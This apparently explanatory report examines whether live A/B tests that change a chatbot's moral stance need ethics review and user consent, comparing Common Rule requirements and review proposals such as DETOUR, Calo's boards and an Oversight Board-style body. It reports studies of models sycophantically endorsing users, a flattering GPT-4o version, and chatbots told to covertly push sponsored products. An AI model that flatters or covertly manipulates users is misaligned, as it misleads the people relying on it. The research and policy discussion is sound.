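The definition of minimal risk requires a board to compare a study's risks with those of daily life. A board can do this for a blood test because people agree that a bruise is a harm and roughly how bad it is. The board has to decide whether a changed moral opinion is a harm before it can make the same comparison.

A single conversation with a chatbot that disagrees with a user about morality plausibly exposes the user to nothing unusual, since people run into moral disagreement all the time from relatives, colleagues and strangers online. That argument is less plausible when the user spends eight weeks with a program that is always available, can keep arguing indefinitely and may store everything the user has told it.

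The definition also doesn't account for the number of people in a study, even when 12 million of them are pushed in the same direction at once. A shift too small to matter to any of them could still change the result of a close vote on a moral question.

A board can judge some parts of the risk without deciding whose ethics are right. It can ask how upset people are likely to be, whether they might make decisions they cannot undo, and whether the model gives its reasons honestly or relies on guilt and fear. If the answers are reassuring, the board could reasonably call those risks minimal. Probably no board could say the same about the opinion itself without deciding which opinion people ought to hold.

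### Why values might not need special treatment

A company could reply that the model its users already have is not neutral. Cheng and colleagues tested 11 widely used models and found that they endorsed people's actions about 50% more often than humans did. They also tested the models on 2,000 Reddit posts in which the community had judged the poster to be at fault. On average, the models judged the poster not to be at fault in 51% of them. Keeping such a model also has moral effects, which no review board has approved.

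A company cannot stop its model from influencing people's views just by telling it to avoid opinions. Fisher and colleagues' neutral chatbot refused to take a position on 76% of the questions in a political test. Yet on little-known policies that liberals tend to favor, such as support for multifamily housing, it still moved both Democrats and Republicans toward the liberal position. Describing an unfamiliar policy may be enough to make it sound sensible. If every version of a model influences people, reviewers cannot treat any of them as a safe, neutral baseline.

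Novelists, preachers and newspaper editors try to influence moral opinions without asking permission, and a teacher doesn't consult an ethics board before assigning a persuasive book. It would be strange to require permission or ethics review for a chatbot that politely explains why it disagrees.

The comparison is weaker when the experiment is secret. A reader knows who wrote a book, and critics can read the same text and answer it. A user in a secret A/B test does not know that the chatbot has begun disputing moral opinions, or that other users have a version that still agrees with everything. Such knowledge can affect how persuasive a chatbot is. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), an experiment with 2,144 Americans, ChatGPT was less persuasive when people had read a warning that its training data favored the opposing party. But Teng and colleagues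 cite the *Science Advances* study as finding that biased writing assistants shifted attitudes even when users had a warning.

The best argument for the company's side is that mistaken defaults are hard to find without comparisons. If Kirk and colleagues had stopped after one session, their results would have favored the warmer models. They needed random assignment and four weeks to show that the appeal faded while the attachment remained. They also estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was already fairly close to the warmth level that produced the most attachment. If ethics review made such experiments too difficult, companies would keep choosing a model's personality from first impressions.

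But Kirk and colleagues ran their trial with ethics approval and informed volunteers. Their results are a reason to do more experiments on models' values, but not to exempt those experiments from review.

A special rule for values would also be hard to enforce, because a company can describe almost any change as one of tone. Kirk and colleagues set out to vary warmth, but at the extremes of their scale sycophancy rose from 37% to 89%. A reviewer would have to examine how a new version affects people's judgment rather than rely on the company's label.

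### Both sides of the example test

In the example test, which version does better may depend on what the company measures. The first three predictions here assume that the company's users would react like Cheng and colleagues' participants.

| Measure | Likely winner | Reasonable objection |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings after a conversation | Current version | People give high ratings to agreement |
| Return visits | Current version | People may come back for flattery |
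| Willingness to repair a conflict | New version | Some relationships are better left broken |
| Users' own verdict a month later | Unknown | The chatbot may have shaped the values behind the verdict |

A woman who tells a chatbot that she does not want to visit her ill father might be making excuses, or he might have beaten her as a child. The chatbot has only what she types to go on. If the version being tested pushes everyone toward reconciliation, it will help some families and send other people back to someone who hurt them. The average outcome could look good even if the second group suffered badly. Before approving the test, a reviewer could ask that the new version find out why a user is estranged before telling her she is wrong.

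The reviewer should also ask about the first day of the test, when users attached to the current version would find the chatbot suddenly critical, with no explanation. Those who rely on it for comfort might take that as rejection. The company could leave out people who use the chatbot mainly for companionship, but then it wouldn't learn how the change affects them.

The current version also puts the woman and her father at risk, which supports the company's case. If it helps her write the message and he dies a week later, she cannot take the decision back.

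The company could, however, start with volunteers by repeating Cheng and colleagues' live experiment with its two real versions. It could follow the volunteers for longer and ask some of the other people in the volunteers' conflicts what happened afterward. A larger live test would then have a narrower purpose, such as looking for rare harms.

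## Can users consent without spoiling the experiment?

Volunteers in a university trial learn what the study involves before they agree to it. Users in a live A/B test have agreed only to the company's terms of service, which Facebook cited as informed consent for its emotion experiment. The company in the example test could explain the test to its users and ask for their consent, but people who know that a chatbot may dispute their moral opinions might respond differently when it does.

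### What the terms of service leave out

Section 46.116 of the Common Rule (Code of Federal Regulations, 2019) lists nine basic pieces of information that researchers must normally give people before a study. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) and *US privacy policy* (2026) supply few of them.

| What the Common Rule requires | What OpenAI's documents provide |
|---|---|
| That the activity is research, with its purpose, length and procedures | A general notice that OpenAI improves its services and conducts research |
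| Foreseeable risks | A warning that answers may be wrong or offensive, but nothing about tests |
| Expected benefits | A general aim of improving the services |
| Alternatives to taking part | Nothing |
| How far records stay confidential | A detailed account |
| Compensation or treatment for injury, if the study exceeds minimal risk | Nothing; the terms limit OpenAI's liability |
| Whom to contact about the research or an injury | General support and privacy contacts |
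| That taking part is voluntary and people can leave without penalty | Freedom to stop using the service |
| Whether researchers may reuse the data without asking again | Notice that OpenAI uses de-identified data for research |

OpenAI's terms do not mention experiments or random assignment, so users cannot learn from them that a test exists. The only sure way to leave a test is to stop using ChatGPT. OpenAI lets users opt out of having their conversations used for training, but those who do could still get a test version.

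The terms also contain clauses that are common in consumer contracts but that an IRB could not accept in a consent form. Under the Common Rule, a consent form may not make people waive their legal rights or release researchers from liability for negligence. OpenAI's terms make users give up jury trials and class actions, and they cap the company's liability at the greater of $100 or what the user paid in the last 12 months.

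Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) allow the company to modify its services "at any time without notice to you". According to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to company policies, Anthropic's July 2026 privacy policy widened its research purposes to include "broader research on AI-related topics such as the societal impacts of AI". Anthropic has a separate privacy policy for people who choose to join its studies, surveys or interviews, but it need not notify users when it changes the model they use.

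A specific request for consent would fill these gaps. The EU AI Act requires one for some tests of high-risk systems, and the DETOUR bill would require large platforms to make one. But a specific request also reveals what the company is testing.

### How knowing about a test changes it

If the woman in the example test knew that the chatbot might criticize her moral opinions, she might discount what it told her about her father, or not mention him at all. Some experiments support this worry. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that ChatGPT persuaded people less after they had read a warning about its political slant. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, found that people followed fewer wrong suggestions from a medical AI when a warning stressed its risk of error.

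Other warnings have had much less effect. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular readers of e-books to choose one from a real catalog in which a fifth of the titles were secretly sponsored. When a chatbot had instructions to push the sponsored books, 61.2% of people picked one. When people were also warned beforehand and saw a "Sponsored" label on each such book, 55.5% did, and the difference was not statistically significant.

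Telling users about an experiment may distort their ratings even when it barely weakens the model's influence on them. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) found that users' evaluations of language models reflected their expectations more than the models' performance. If a company announced a "more honest" version, users might rate it well because of the announcement rather than the model's behavior.

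The company can reduce this problem by telling users in both arms that they may get a version that disagrees with them more often. Any difference between the arms would still be due to the version, although the result would describe users who had been told about the change. That may be the right group to study. OpenAI has promised to announce even subtle updates, and a company that does so will release its new model to users who know about the change.

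Differences between users who volunteer and those who don't are harder to correct for. Suppose the new version would upset 10% of all users, and these users are half as likely as others to volunteer. They would make up only about 5% of the volunteers. Random assignment would keep the two arms alike, but the company would still underestimate by nearly half how many people a full release would upset.

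### What 625 volunteers could show

One trial shows both the strengths and the limits of consent. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid ChatGPT users in the United States to stop using AI assistants. They randomly assigned 625 people to abstain for either two weeks or one day, and a browser extension blocked 36 services during that time. Stanford's IRB approved the study, and all participants gave informed consent.

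Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the one-day group. Two weeks after the study period, when people could use AI again, the difference was 0.16. The two-week group also saw more people in person. The researchers found no significant effect on emotional state or general well-being.

Unlike the MIT study of ChatGPT, the trial had a group that went without a chatbot, so the researchers could study the effect of going without one. A company could not have run this trial in secret, because people notice when ChatGPT stops working. The researchers also measured loneliness and social contact, which a company cannot determine from its usage logs.

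But these were unusual users. Zhao and colleagues screened 7,900 people and invited the 1,250 who met all their criteria, which included being willing to give up AI for $40 a week. This excluded anyone who would have wanted more, perhaps including the people most dependent on a chatbot. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, and relationships or personal reflection made up only 3.2% of the topics in the conversations they shared. The result is therefore weak evidence about people who use a chatbot for company.

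Participants also knew what they were giving up, and some may have reported the improvement they thought the researchers wanted. The one-day group was partly meant to limit this effect, since its members had also agreed to abstain. At the follow-up, the two-week group reported using AI less than the one-day group, but ChatGPT usage data from the 326 people who shared it showed no significant difference. People may have exaggerated how much they had cut down, or the data may have covered too few of them to show a difference.

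More people dropped out of the one-day group (26%) than the two-week group (14%), possibly because the bonus for abstaining was $5.71 for one day and $80 for two weeks. The researchers adjusted for the missing answers, but no adjustment can fully recover what those people would have reported.

### Could a board waive consent?

An IRB can waive consent only if it finds that a study meets all five conditions in section 46.116(f)(3). The example test would fare as follows:

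1. The study must carry no more than minimal risk. Polite disagreement probably meets this standard for most adults. But the company has not excluded people in crisis, and a board could hardly call eight weeks of moral criticism minimal risk for them.
2. The study could not practicably go ahead without the waiver. The company can argue that notice would change users' ratings and return visits. But Cheng and colleagues studied a similar question with volunteers, so a board could insist on starting that way and grant a waiver only for what volunteers cannot show.
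3. If the study uses identifiable information, it could not practicably do without it. The company has to link each account to a version for eight weeks, so it needs account records. It does not need staff to read conversations in order to count return visits, and a board could forbid that.
4. The waiver must not adversely affect people's rights and welfare. Here the board would consider what people lose by not being asked. The woman loses the chance to refuse the new version or to be more skeptical of its advice. For users in the EU, an American board also could not waive the explicit consent that the GDPR probably requires for the survey.
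5. Whenever appropriate, people must get more information afterwards. The company could easily message every account, but its plan does not include this.

The test as planned would probably not qualify. The company could improve its chances by excluding minors and people in distress, shortening the test, and telling everyone about it at the end. It would still have to convince the board that a study of volunteers could not answer its research question.

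A board can also approve a consent process that omits some of the nine elements. For example, the consent form in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* did not mention that some participants would read a description of the wrong model. They learned this in a debriefing, and the ethics board judged that the omission posed no risk of harm. The Common Rule limits such omissions, though. On its face, it allows a board to waive consent entirely, but not to approve a consent form that leaves out what a reasonable person would want to know.

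### Alternatives to asking everyone about every test

An opt-in panel, similar to the "alpha" phase that OpenAI proposed in 2025, would give users the clearest choice. People would join knowing they would get experimental models, and could leave at any time. The panel could be large. Detecting the rise in psychosis or mania in the earlier worked example takes about 1.2 million people across two arms, or one in a thousand of the company's users. However, enthusiasts would probably be overrepresented, which would make the results less valid.

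Volunteers will accept tests of unpleasant chatbot behavior. In *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), researchers warned participants that some scenarios might show a chatbot misleading people or manipulating their emotions, and let them skip any they found objectionable, but nobody did. Every participant in Hackenburg's experiments on political persuasion, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), also gave informed consent. But a volunteer panel needs better terms than early access usually offers. Under OpenAI's *Service Terms*, alpha and beta services come "as-is", so a user who signs up for one gets fewer assurances than before.

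General consent in advance would reach more people. When users open an account, the company could ask whether it may include them in future tests of how the model talks and how readily it disagrees. Someone who agreed months ago is unlikely to be on guard when a test begins, so the answers should be more natural than after a specific warning. But people would be agreeing without knowing what they will get. The woman might welcome tests of tone but object to one in which the model criticizes how she treats her family.

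The Common Rule allows a similar arrangement called broad consent, but only for storing and later using identifiable data and biological samples, so it would not authorize giving people a new version of a chatbot. Its requirements are still a useful model. Researchers must describe the types of research well enough that a reasonable person would expect them, and must warn people that they might have refused some of the studies if they had known the details.

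A standing opt-out would let users decline experiments through a switch in their account settings. It protects people who know about it and feel strongly enough to use it. If few do, the experiment loses little validity, but the switch also protects few people. The company should remove users who opt out before random assignment so that the experimental groups stay comparable. The opt-out would not protect anyone from the tested behavior if the company later released it to everyone.

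Telling users about a test after it ends does not reduce that test's validity, though users who have had several notices may become suspicious of the next version. Debriefing can also be quick. Jakesch and colleagues sent participants an explanation of their experiment on writing assistants and a link to balanced information about social media. The 1,469 people who completed this debriefing took a median of 109 seconds.

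Telling people afterward is a poor way to undo influence, however. Salvi and colleagues told people which books had been sponsored, then let them reconsider whether to keep their book or take a dollar. In the arms where the chatbot had pushed sponsored books, the share keeping their book fell by only about 5 percentage points, from between 30% and 39%. In the *Science Advances* study of biased writing assistants, warning people after they had used the assistant did not reduce its effect on their attitudes. A notice after eight weeks may also come too late for the woman, because her father may have died by then.

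Public registration would let outsiders see that a test is happening. The company could publish the dates, the number of users, the outcomes it will measure and the general subject, such as how the model handles moral disagreement, without describing the two versions or who gets which. Few users would read the entry, so it would hardly affect their behavior unless the press reported on it. Registration gives individuals no choice, but it makes it harder for a company to drop an unwelcome measure after seeing the results. Zhao and colleagues had registered a simpler analysis than the one they led with. They disclosed the change and reported that an analysis closer to the original plan gave similar results, and readers could check their account of that plan only because it was registered.

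For the example test, the company would do best to combine general consent with public registration and a notice at the end. Users could choose whether to be in tests, and the company could still observe fairly natural behavior, but the results would not include people who refuse.

### Minors and people in distress

OpenAI lets people use ChatGPT from age 13, but those under 18 need a parent's permission. Federal rules generally require a parent to agree, separately from that permission, before a child takes part in research. A company could ask for this agreement through linked parent and teen accounts, which OpenAI already offers. But parents who link accounts are probably more involved than most, and their children may be at less risk.

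It is easier to leave minors out. OpenAI's privacy policy allows the company to estimate users' ages, but an estimate will sometimes mistake a 16-year-old for an adult. A test without minors also cannot show how the new version affects them, so the company should not release that version to them based on results from adults.

People in distress are harder to exclude because their condition can change during the test. At OpenAI's estimated rate, about 8,400 people in each arm of 12 million would show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. Some of them would have been well when they agreed to take part. Asking for consent during a crisis would be no better, since the person may not be able to weigh the request.

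The company could instead decide in advance that if a user shows signs of crisis, the chatbot will stop disputing their moral opinions and follow its safety procedures. It would still have to count that user in the group they were originally assigned to. Otherwise, the results would leave out users harmed by the new version and make it look safer than it is.

The notice at the end could also reinforce a user's paranoid beliefs, because it would tell them that the company had secretly changed their chatbot. Asking for general consent before any tests begin would at least avoid that surprise, which is another reason to prefer it to notice afterwards alone.

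## What outside review has been proposed?

Even a good consent process would leave out the estranged father in the example test, because he is not a user, but a reviewer could consider him before the test begins. Lawyers, ethicists and legislators have proposed several kinds of review since 2013, but most of these proposals would let the company choose its own reviewers.

The proposals differ on what triggers a review, who appoints and pays the reviewers, whether they can stop a test, and what the public learns.

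### Committees of employees

The legal scholar Ryan Calo made an early proposal in *Consumer Subject Review Boards* (2013), the year before the public learned of Facebook's emotion experiment. Calo worried about what companies could do with detailed knowledge of their customers. For example, a company with enough data could learn when and where the willpower of someone trying to give up junk food fails, and so when to approach her.

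Calo suggested that the FTC, the Commerce Department or industry should commission a counterpart to the Belmont Report for consumer research. Each company that studies consumers on a large scale would then set up a small committee of employees with varied training, such as law and engineering, and give it fixed rules. The committee would quickly clear projects plainly meant to benefit consumers. It would look more closely at projects such as a study of how long moviegoers will sit through commercials before demanding a refund.

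This trigger depends on who a study is meant to benefit, so a company couldn't avoid review by calling its study "product development". But it can present almost any test as good for its customers. OpenAI could have said that HH, the flattering version of GPT-4o, gave users responses they preferred.

Calo didn't want companies to copy IRBs, because companies have to move quickly, protect trade secrets and satisfy investors. He called his idea a thought experiment and expected some companies to game it. He did not specify whether a board could veto a study or would have to publish its decisions. He thought the FTC might offer a safe harbor from enforcement to companies whose boards were robust and transparent enough.

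After the Facebook controversy, Calo argued that the company would have fared better with such a board, according to an article excerpted in Stanford CIS's *Not all creepy*, because it would have had established criteria and a record of when and why it approved the experiment. That record would have helped outsiders judge the decision if Facebook had released it, but keeping one might not have changed what Facebook decided. In 2014, Facebook set up a review group, with five employees as members, that was close to what Calo had described.

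### Inside or outside the company?

In *Beyond IRBs*, Tene and Polonetsky, who were both at the Future of Privacy Forum, consider the choices that Calo left open. They regard federal funding as an arbitrary reason to require ethics review, but they accept that a board can't review every business decision. One solution would be to review only studies that a company intends to publish. However, they doubt this distinction would work, since a company might post the results of a product test on its website or use them in marketing.

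Tene and Polonetsky see problems with both internal and external boards. Critics may not trust an internal board, so it would need membership rules, detailed records and perhaps a regulator to check its work afterwards. An external board could serve many companies, including those too small to run their own, and build up shared standards. But companies would have to show it many confidential plans, and it would struggle to follow their tests over time. Tene and Polonetsky don't choose between the two, but they cite a warning from another scholar, Curtis Naser, that a board with less power than an IRB becomes merely advisory.

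They also want ethical principles to cover research that affects people even if it uses no personal data. This matters for chatbots because a company can remove every name from its records and still change how a model talks to people.

The Obama administration tried to put a review board into privacy law. Its draft *Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights Act* (2015), which never passed, dealt with companies that analyze personal data in ways that are unreasonable given the context in which people supplied it. Such a company would normally have to give people extra notice and control. It could avoid this duty if a Privacy Review Board supervised the analysis and found that:

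- extra notice and control would be impractical;
- the analysis was likely to bring substantial benefits, and not only to the company;
- the company had taken reasonable steps to reduce the privacy risks;
- the likely benefits outweighed those risks.

The FTC would have approved each board, internal or external, after public comment. The second finding would have been a useful test for chatbot experiments, since a study that only helped a company keep users would have failed it. But few A/B tests would have reached a board. The draft treated foreseeable use of data to improve a product as part of the context, so a company could argue that ordinary product testing was reasonable and needed no supervision. Even if a board refused, the company could still have gone ahead with the analysis if it gave people the notice and control.

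### What the DETOUR bill would require

The DETOUR bill comes closer than any other proposal to legally requiring review of live experiments. It mainly targets "dark patterns", interfaces designed to trick people into choices such as handing over their data. Senators Mark Warner and Deb Fischer introduced the first version, the U.S. Senate's *Deceptive Experiences To Online Users Reduction Act* (2019). Amy Klobuchar and John Thune joined them for the 2021 and 2023 versions.

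The bill applies to online services with more than 100 million authenticated users in any 30-day period, if the FTC has jurisdiction over the company. ChatGPT would easily qualify, but a small companion app would not, however risky its tests were. Under the U.S. Senate's version of 2021, a company that runs behavioral or psychological experiments on its users would have to:

1. get informed consent from each user before dividing users into groups for an experiment (agreeing to the terms of service does not count);
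2. tell users, at least every 90 days, the general purpose of any experiment that included them;
3. tell the public, just as often, about experiments meant to increase engagement or "product conversion", which roughly means getting people to buy or sign up;
4. set up an "independent review board" with the power to approve, change or reject every experiment;
5. register the board with the FTC, and report its members' names, résumés, pay and conflicts of interest, how it reports to management, and how it can veto a study;
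6. delete the data if the company finds that it did not properly obtain consent and cannot get it within two business days, or end the experiment if it cannot delete the data.

The FTC would write rules for the boards and enforce the law, but it would not review experiments itself. It would treat a violation as a breach of a rule against unfair or deceptive practices, so it could seek fines for a first offense.

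The consent requirement is stricter than the Common Rule in one respect, because the board cannot waive it. A company would have to ask for consent even if the risk was tiny and asking would spoil the test. But the requirement applies only when a company divides users into groups, so a company could give everyone an untested version at once without their consent. The law would then contain the double standard that Meyer calls the A/B illusion.

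### How the three versions differ

| | 2019 | 2021 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments covered | Any study of people's behavior | Any study of people's behavior | Only studies with interventions designed to alter or manipulate users' emotions |
| Ages at which consent does not count | Under 13 | Under 13 | Under 17 |
| What users learn every 90 days | Which engagement or conversion experiments they were in | The general purpose of any experiment that included them | The general purpose of any covered experiment that included them |
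| Deletion of data obtained without valid consent | Not required | Required | Required |
| Process for opting out after consenting | Not required | Not required | Required |
| Who defines harmless design changes | An industry standards body and the FTC | An industry standards body and the FTC | The FTC, drawing on work by the National Institute of Standards and Technology |

The most important change is in the first row. The 2019 and 2021 versions define an experiment so broadly that even a test of button colors seems to count, because it studies what users do. Bing, with its 200 experiments a day, would have needed consent for each one. The bill provides for a list of harmless conduct, such as small layout changes based on preference tests, but that list explains which designs count as manipulative and does not clearly exempt the tests themselves from the consent requirement.

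The U.S. Senate's 2023 version solves that problem, but its definition depends on what the experimenter intended, so it would not cover a test that upset millions of people by accident. It would probably still cover Facebook's emotion experiment, because Facebook changed users' feeds to see whether their emotions would change. It might not cover a test that makes a chatbot more willing to dispute moral opinions, since the company could say that it wanted to change the model's candor and wasn't trying to affect anyone's feelings. OpenAI could have said much the same about HH.

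The sponsors' summary, *Warner, Fischer Lead Bipartisan Reintroduction of Legislation to Ban Manipulative 'Dark Patterns'* (2023), from Senator Mark Warner's office, does not reflect this change. It still describes a ban on "behavioral experiments" without consent. That was a fair description of the previous version, which Klobuchar had described similarly in a press release from Warner's office (2021).

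### How independent DETOUR's board would be

Under the bill, the company itself sets up and "formally" designates its "independent review board", which the sponsors' 2023 summary calls an "internal Independent Review Board". The bill does not prevent a company from filling the board with employees, and the company would presumably pay the members. It would have to report their pay and conflicts of interest to the FTC, but the bill does not require the company or the FTC to publish this information.

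All three versions of the bill would require the FTC to write standards that protect boards from "improper or undue influence" by the company. The agency would have one year under the first two versions and two years under the third. Strong standards could require outside members or protect reviewers from dismissal. Weak ones could allow a board much like Facebook's group of five, except that the bill would give it the legal power to stop a test.

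The 2019 and 2021 versions of the bill would have let large companies form a separate standards body, with at least one director who represented users and took no money from the industry. But the body would have written design guidance rather than reviewed experiments, and companies that relied on its guidance in good faith would have been safe from enforcement under the bill. The 2023 version dropped the body and tied the safe harbor to the FTC's own definitions.

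The 2023 bill never left committee. BillTrack50 (2023), a legislation-tracking site, lists it as dead on January 3, 2025, when that Congress ended, and AGORA's *DETOUR Act* (2023), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, marks it as defunct. It does not appear to have been reintroduced.

### Questions for the team running the test

Companies could also ask the people who run A/B tests to examine the ethics of their own work. The DEC methodology, named after the Digital Ethics Center, is a framework for this based on four principles that Tom Beauchamp and James Childress developed for medicine: respecting people's choices, treating them fairly, not harming them, and doing them good. It covers a test from planning to the reporting of results and includes a list of questions for the team, such as whether any of the principles conflict and how much weight the team gave to each.

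The framework also calls for ethical "guardrails" alongside the measures that companies already use to protect their revenue and the validity of their results. In a chatbot test, a guardrail might stop the test if signs of distress passed a set limit. This would fit how product teams work and could catch harm during a test. However, someone would have to choose the limit, and a team with a launch date has a reason to set it high.

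The framework is voluntary and meant to supplement the law. Its questions can help a team that wants to behave well, but they give no one outside the team the power to reject a test. In 2017, Benbunan-Fich proposed an independent user advocacy board to educate the public and receive complaints about unethical experiments. Users can complain only about tests they know of, so the board would also need companies to disclose their tests.

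### Reviewing effects on society

Stanford University created its Ethics and Society Review to cover the effects on society that IRBs leave out. The review began with grants for AI research. Researchers who apply to certain grant programs at the university describe how their project could harm society and what they will do about it. Faculty from several fields read the statement and may ask for changes. The university releases the money only after the researchers complete the review.

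A company could copy this arrangement by withholding computing time or a place in the testing schedule, instead of a grant, until a team's review was complete. The reviewers could then ask about the father in the example test, or about what the company would do with a technique for changing people's moral opinions. But the Stanford reviewers mostly see projects at an early stage, while a chatbot company may change a model several times in a month. The company would have to decide which changes were large enough to send back for review.

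Jordan (2019), in *Designing an Artificial Intelligence Research Review Committee*, offers a way to make that decision. Her model is the biosafety committee, which reviews genetic engineering and demands more scrutiny for more dangerous work. She sorts AI systems into four risk groups, and human decision-making features in all of them:

1. The system poses no threat to people's welfare or capacity to make decisions. Her example is a game that adjusts to its player.
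2. It could interfere with them to a limited extent, as autocorrect might if people forgot how to spell.
3. It could interfere significantly with their decisions, their welfare or their idea of themselves. Jordan's example is an AI to which people become emotionally attached, like the one in the film *AI*.
4. It could do irreparable damage, as an uncontrollable superintelligence might.

Some classroom demonstrations would need no review, and other low-risk work would need only a notice to the local committee. Riskier projects would need the committee's approval before they began. The most serious projects would also go to a federal committee, which Congress would have to create. The federal committee would also advise on tests of an autonomous system on a representative group of people in an uncontrolled setting.

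The risk groups need more work before a company could apply them. A companion chatbot seems to belong in group 3, but Jordan lists projects from that group under three different levels of review. A general chatbot might belong in group 2 when it drafts an email and in group 3 when someone confides in it every night.

Each local committee would have at least seven members, only one of whom would have to come from outside the institution. Jordan leaves open whether overhead charges or review fees should fund the committees. She also proposes a public database of projects, similar to clinical trial registries. AI companies might object that this would expose trade secrets, but she points out that drug companies register their trials and still protect theirs.

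### Boards that judge a company's values

Other proposals concern a company's decisions as a whole. An AI company could set up an ethics board to advise its directors, oversee the release of models or interpret the company's published principles. The board could also act as a kind of IRB that considers society as well as research subjects. If the board were a separate legal entity, it could serve several companies, and a company could agree by contract to be bound by some of the board's decisions. These proposals usually aim to prevent large-scale harm from accidents and misuse, so a company would have to add user experiments to the board's duties.

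Meta's Oversight Board is the most developed example of an outside body with binding powers over a technology company. It decides whether Meta was right to leave up or take down particular posts. Meta funds the board through a trust rather than paying its members directly.

Two of the board's members want AI companies to set up similar bodies. Yoshino and Lemos (2026), in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, list what such a body would need as a minimum:

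- funding that the company cannot take back;
- members from around the world, with fixed terms, whom nobody can remove without cause;
- a defined remit that can adapt as the company's work changes;
- published decisions with reasons;
- a clear line between binding decisions and advice, with a public response from the company to both.

Yoshino and Lemos also want the body to control its own membership and to apply standards that the company cannot change when they become inconvenient. These conditions come much closer to independent review than DETOUR's do. Yoshino and Lemos have an obvious interest in their own board's reputation, although they admit that it is far from perfect. By July 2026 the board had issued more than 200 binding decisions and more than 300 recommendations. By its own count, Meta had adopted about three-quarters of the recommendations at least in part.

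They contrast this with Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints a majority of Anthropic's directors. The trust's governing agreement is not public, its trustees serve one-year terms, and shareholders can override it in ways that outsiders do not fully understand. Choosing directors may influence how a company treats its users, but unlike a review board, the trust does not have outsiders review each experiment.

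Yoshino and Lemos want the new bodies to decide whether a company's specific actions match its stated values. They do not discuss experiments on users, but a test that changes a model's values could be one of those actions. The timing of review would be harder to adapt, because the Oversight Board rules on posts that Meta has already left up or removed, while a board reviewing an experiment would have to act before users received the new version. Someone would also have to refer the test to the board, since users who do not know about it cannot appeal.

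A company's stated values may not settle the matter either, since a board could reasonably find that both versions in the example test comply with a document like OpenAI's Model Spec. The board's published reasons would still be useful by showing the public how the company's principles apply in a real case.

### The White House accord's auditors

Six companies have recently agreed to another kind of outside scrutiny. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX will form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026. These deadlines implement the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 29, 2026. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI.) Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by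 January 31, 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

An auditor normally compares what a company does with a standard, so whether auditors would examine A/B tests depends on a standards document that is not yet due. If the standards cover only matters such as security and dangerous capabilities, the auditors will have little reason to ask about those tests. The reported commitments do not mention experiments on users.

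The standards could apply to such experiments indirectly if they covered how companies approve changes to their models. An auditor might then have asked OpenAI whether it tested HH for sycophancy and what it did about its testers' doubts. But an audit of controls checks whether a company followed its own procedure, so a company can pass without consent or ethics review if its procedure doesn't require them.

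The company also hires the auditor, and an audit usually takes place after the tests have run. Auditors would therefore be a poor substitute for a board that approves tests in advance, but they could support one. If the standards required each company to keep a list of its live behavior tests, with the risks considered and the approver of each, an auditor could check a sample. Companies would not have to make their product plans public.

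### The example test under each proposal

No proposal was written for live experiments on a model's values. The first two versions of DETOUR would cover these experiments because they cover nearly every experiment on users. Under those versions, the company in the example test would need its board's approval and consent from all 24 million people in the two arms. The 2023 version would probably require neither, unless the company had designed the new model to work on people's emotions, for instance by making the woman feel guilty about her father.

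One of Calo's committees might clear the test quickly, since the company is trying to correct a model that agrees too readily. Under the DEC methodology, the team would judge for itself whether it was respecting users' choices. The father would get little attention under either proposal, and more from a review like Stanford's or from Jordan's committee, which considers risks to human well-being in general. Both would need changes to suit a company that tests new versions all year.

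A body like the Oversight Board would have the best claim to independence. It would need the power to review tests beforehand and a rule for which tests the company must submit. Jordan's risk groups could serve as that rule if they were clearer. For example, the company could change a button's color without review but would have to submit a change in how the model argues about family duty.

### The proposals compared

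| Proposal | What triggers review | Who appoints and pays the reviewers | Can they stop a test? | What is made public | Fit with live tests of model values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calo's consumer subject review boards | Large-scale consumer research, with closer review unless it clearly benefits consumers | The company, from its own staff | Not specified | General principles; publication of decisions not specified | Could cover them with little change |
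| Privacy Review Boards (2015 draft law) | Analysis of personal data that is unreasonable in context, without extra notice and control | Internal or external, with FTC approval; payment not specified | No; the company could give notice and control instead | The FTC's reasons for rejecting a board | Poor; product tests would often escape |
| DETOUR, 2019 and 2021 | Any behavioral experiment by a very large online service | The company | Yes | Engagement and conversion experiments, every 90 days | Covers them, along with trivial tests |
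| DETOUR, 2023 | Experiments designed to alter or manipulate emotions | The company | Yes | Covered engagement and conversion experiments, every 90 days | Covers only some |
| DEC methodology | Any A/B test at a company that adopts it | Mainly the team itself | Only if the company gives someone that power | No fixed requirement | Covers live tests; needs questions about values |
| Stanford's Ethics and Society Review | An application to a participating grant program | The university | It can hold up the grant | No public decision on each project required | Needs a company equivalent of the grant |
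| Jordan's committee | The risk group of the AI system and the setting | The institution, with one outside member; funding left open | Yes, for projects that need approval | A registry of projects | Needs clearer risk groups for chatbots |
| AI ethics board | Whatever its charter covers | Usually the company, directly or through a separate entity | Only if its charter or contract allows it | Depends on its charter | Needs user experiments added to its duties |
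| Body like the Oversight Board (Yoshino and Lemos) | Company decisions within a defined remit | The body controls its membership; the company funds it irrevocably | Yes, if tests are among its binding decisions | Decisions, reasons and the company's responses | Needs review before a test begins |
| White House accord's auditors | Standards due by January 31, 2027 | The company hires them | No such power announced | Not yet known | Depends on the standards |

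## Would outside review protect users, and at what cost?

There is surprisingly little good evidence on whether ethics review protects people, even though American universities have worked with IRBs for about fifty years. The best evidence on what review needs to work comes from two bodies outside the IRB system. One is a Swiss university committee that could only advise, and the other is Meta's Oversight Board, which can make decisions that bind the company on a narrow set of questions.

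### What is known about IRBs

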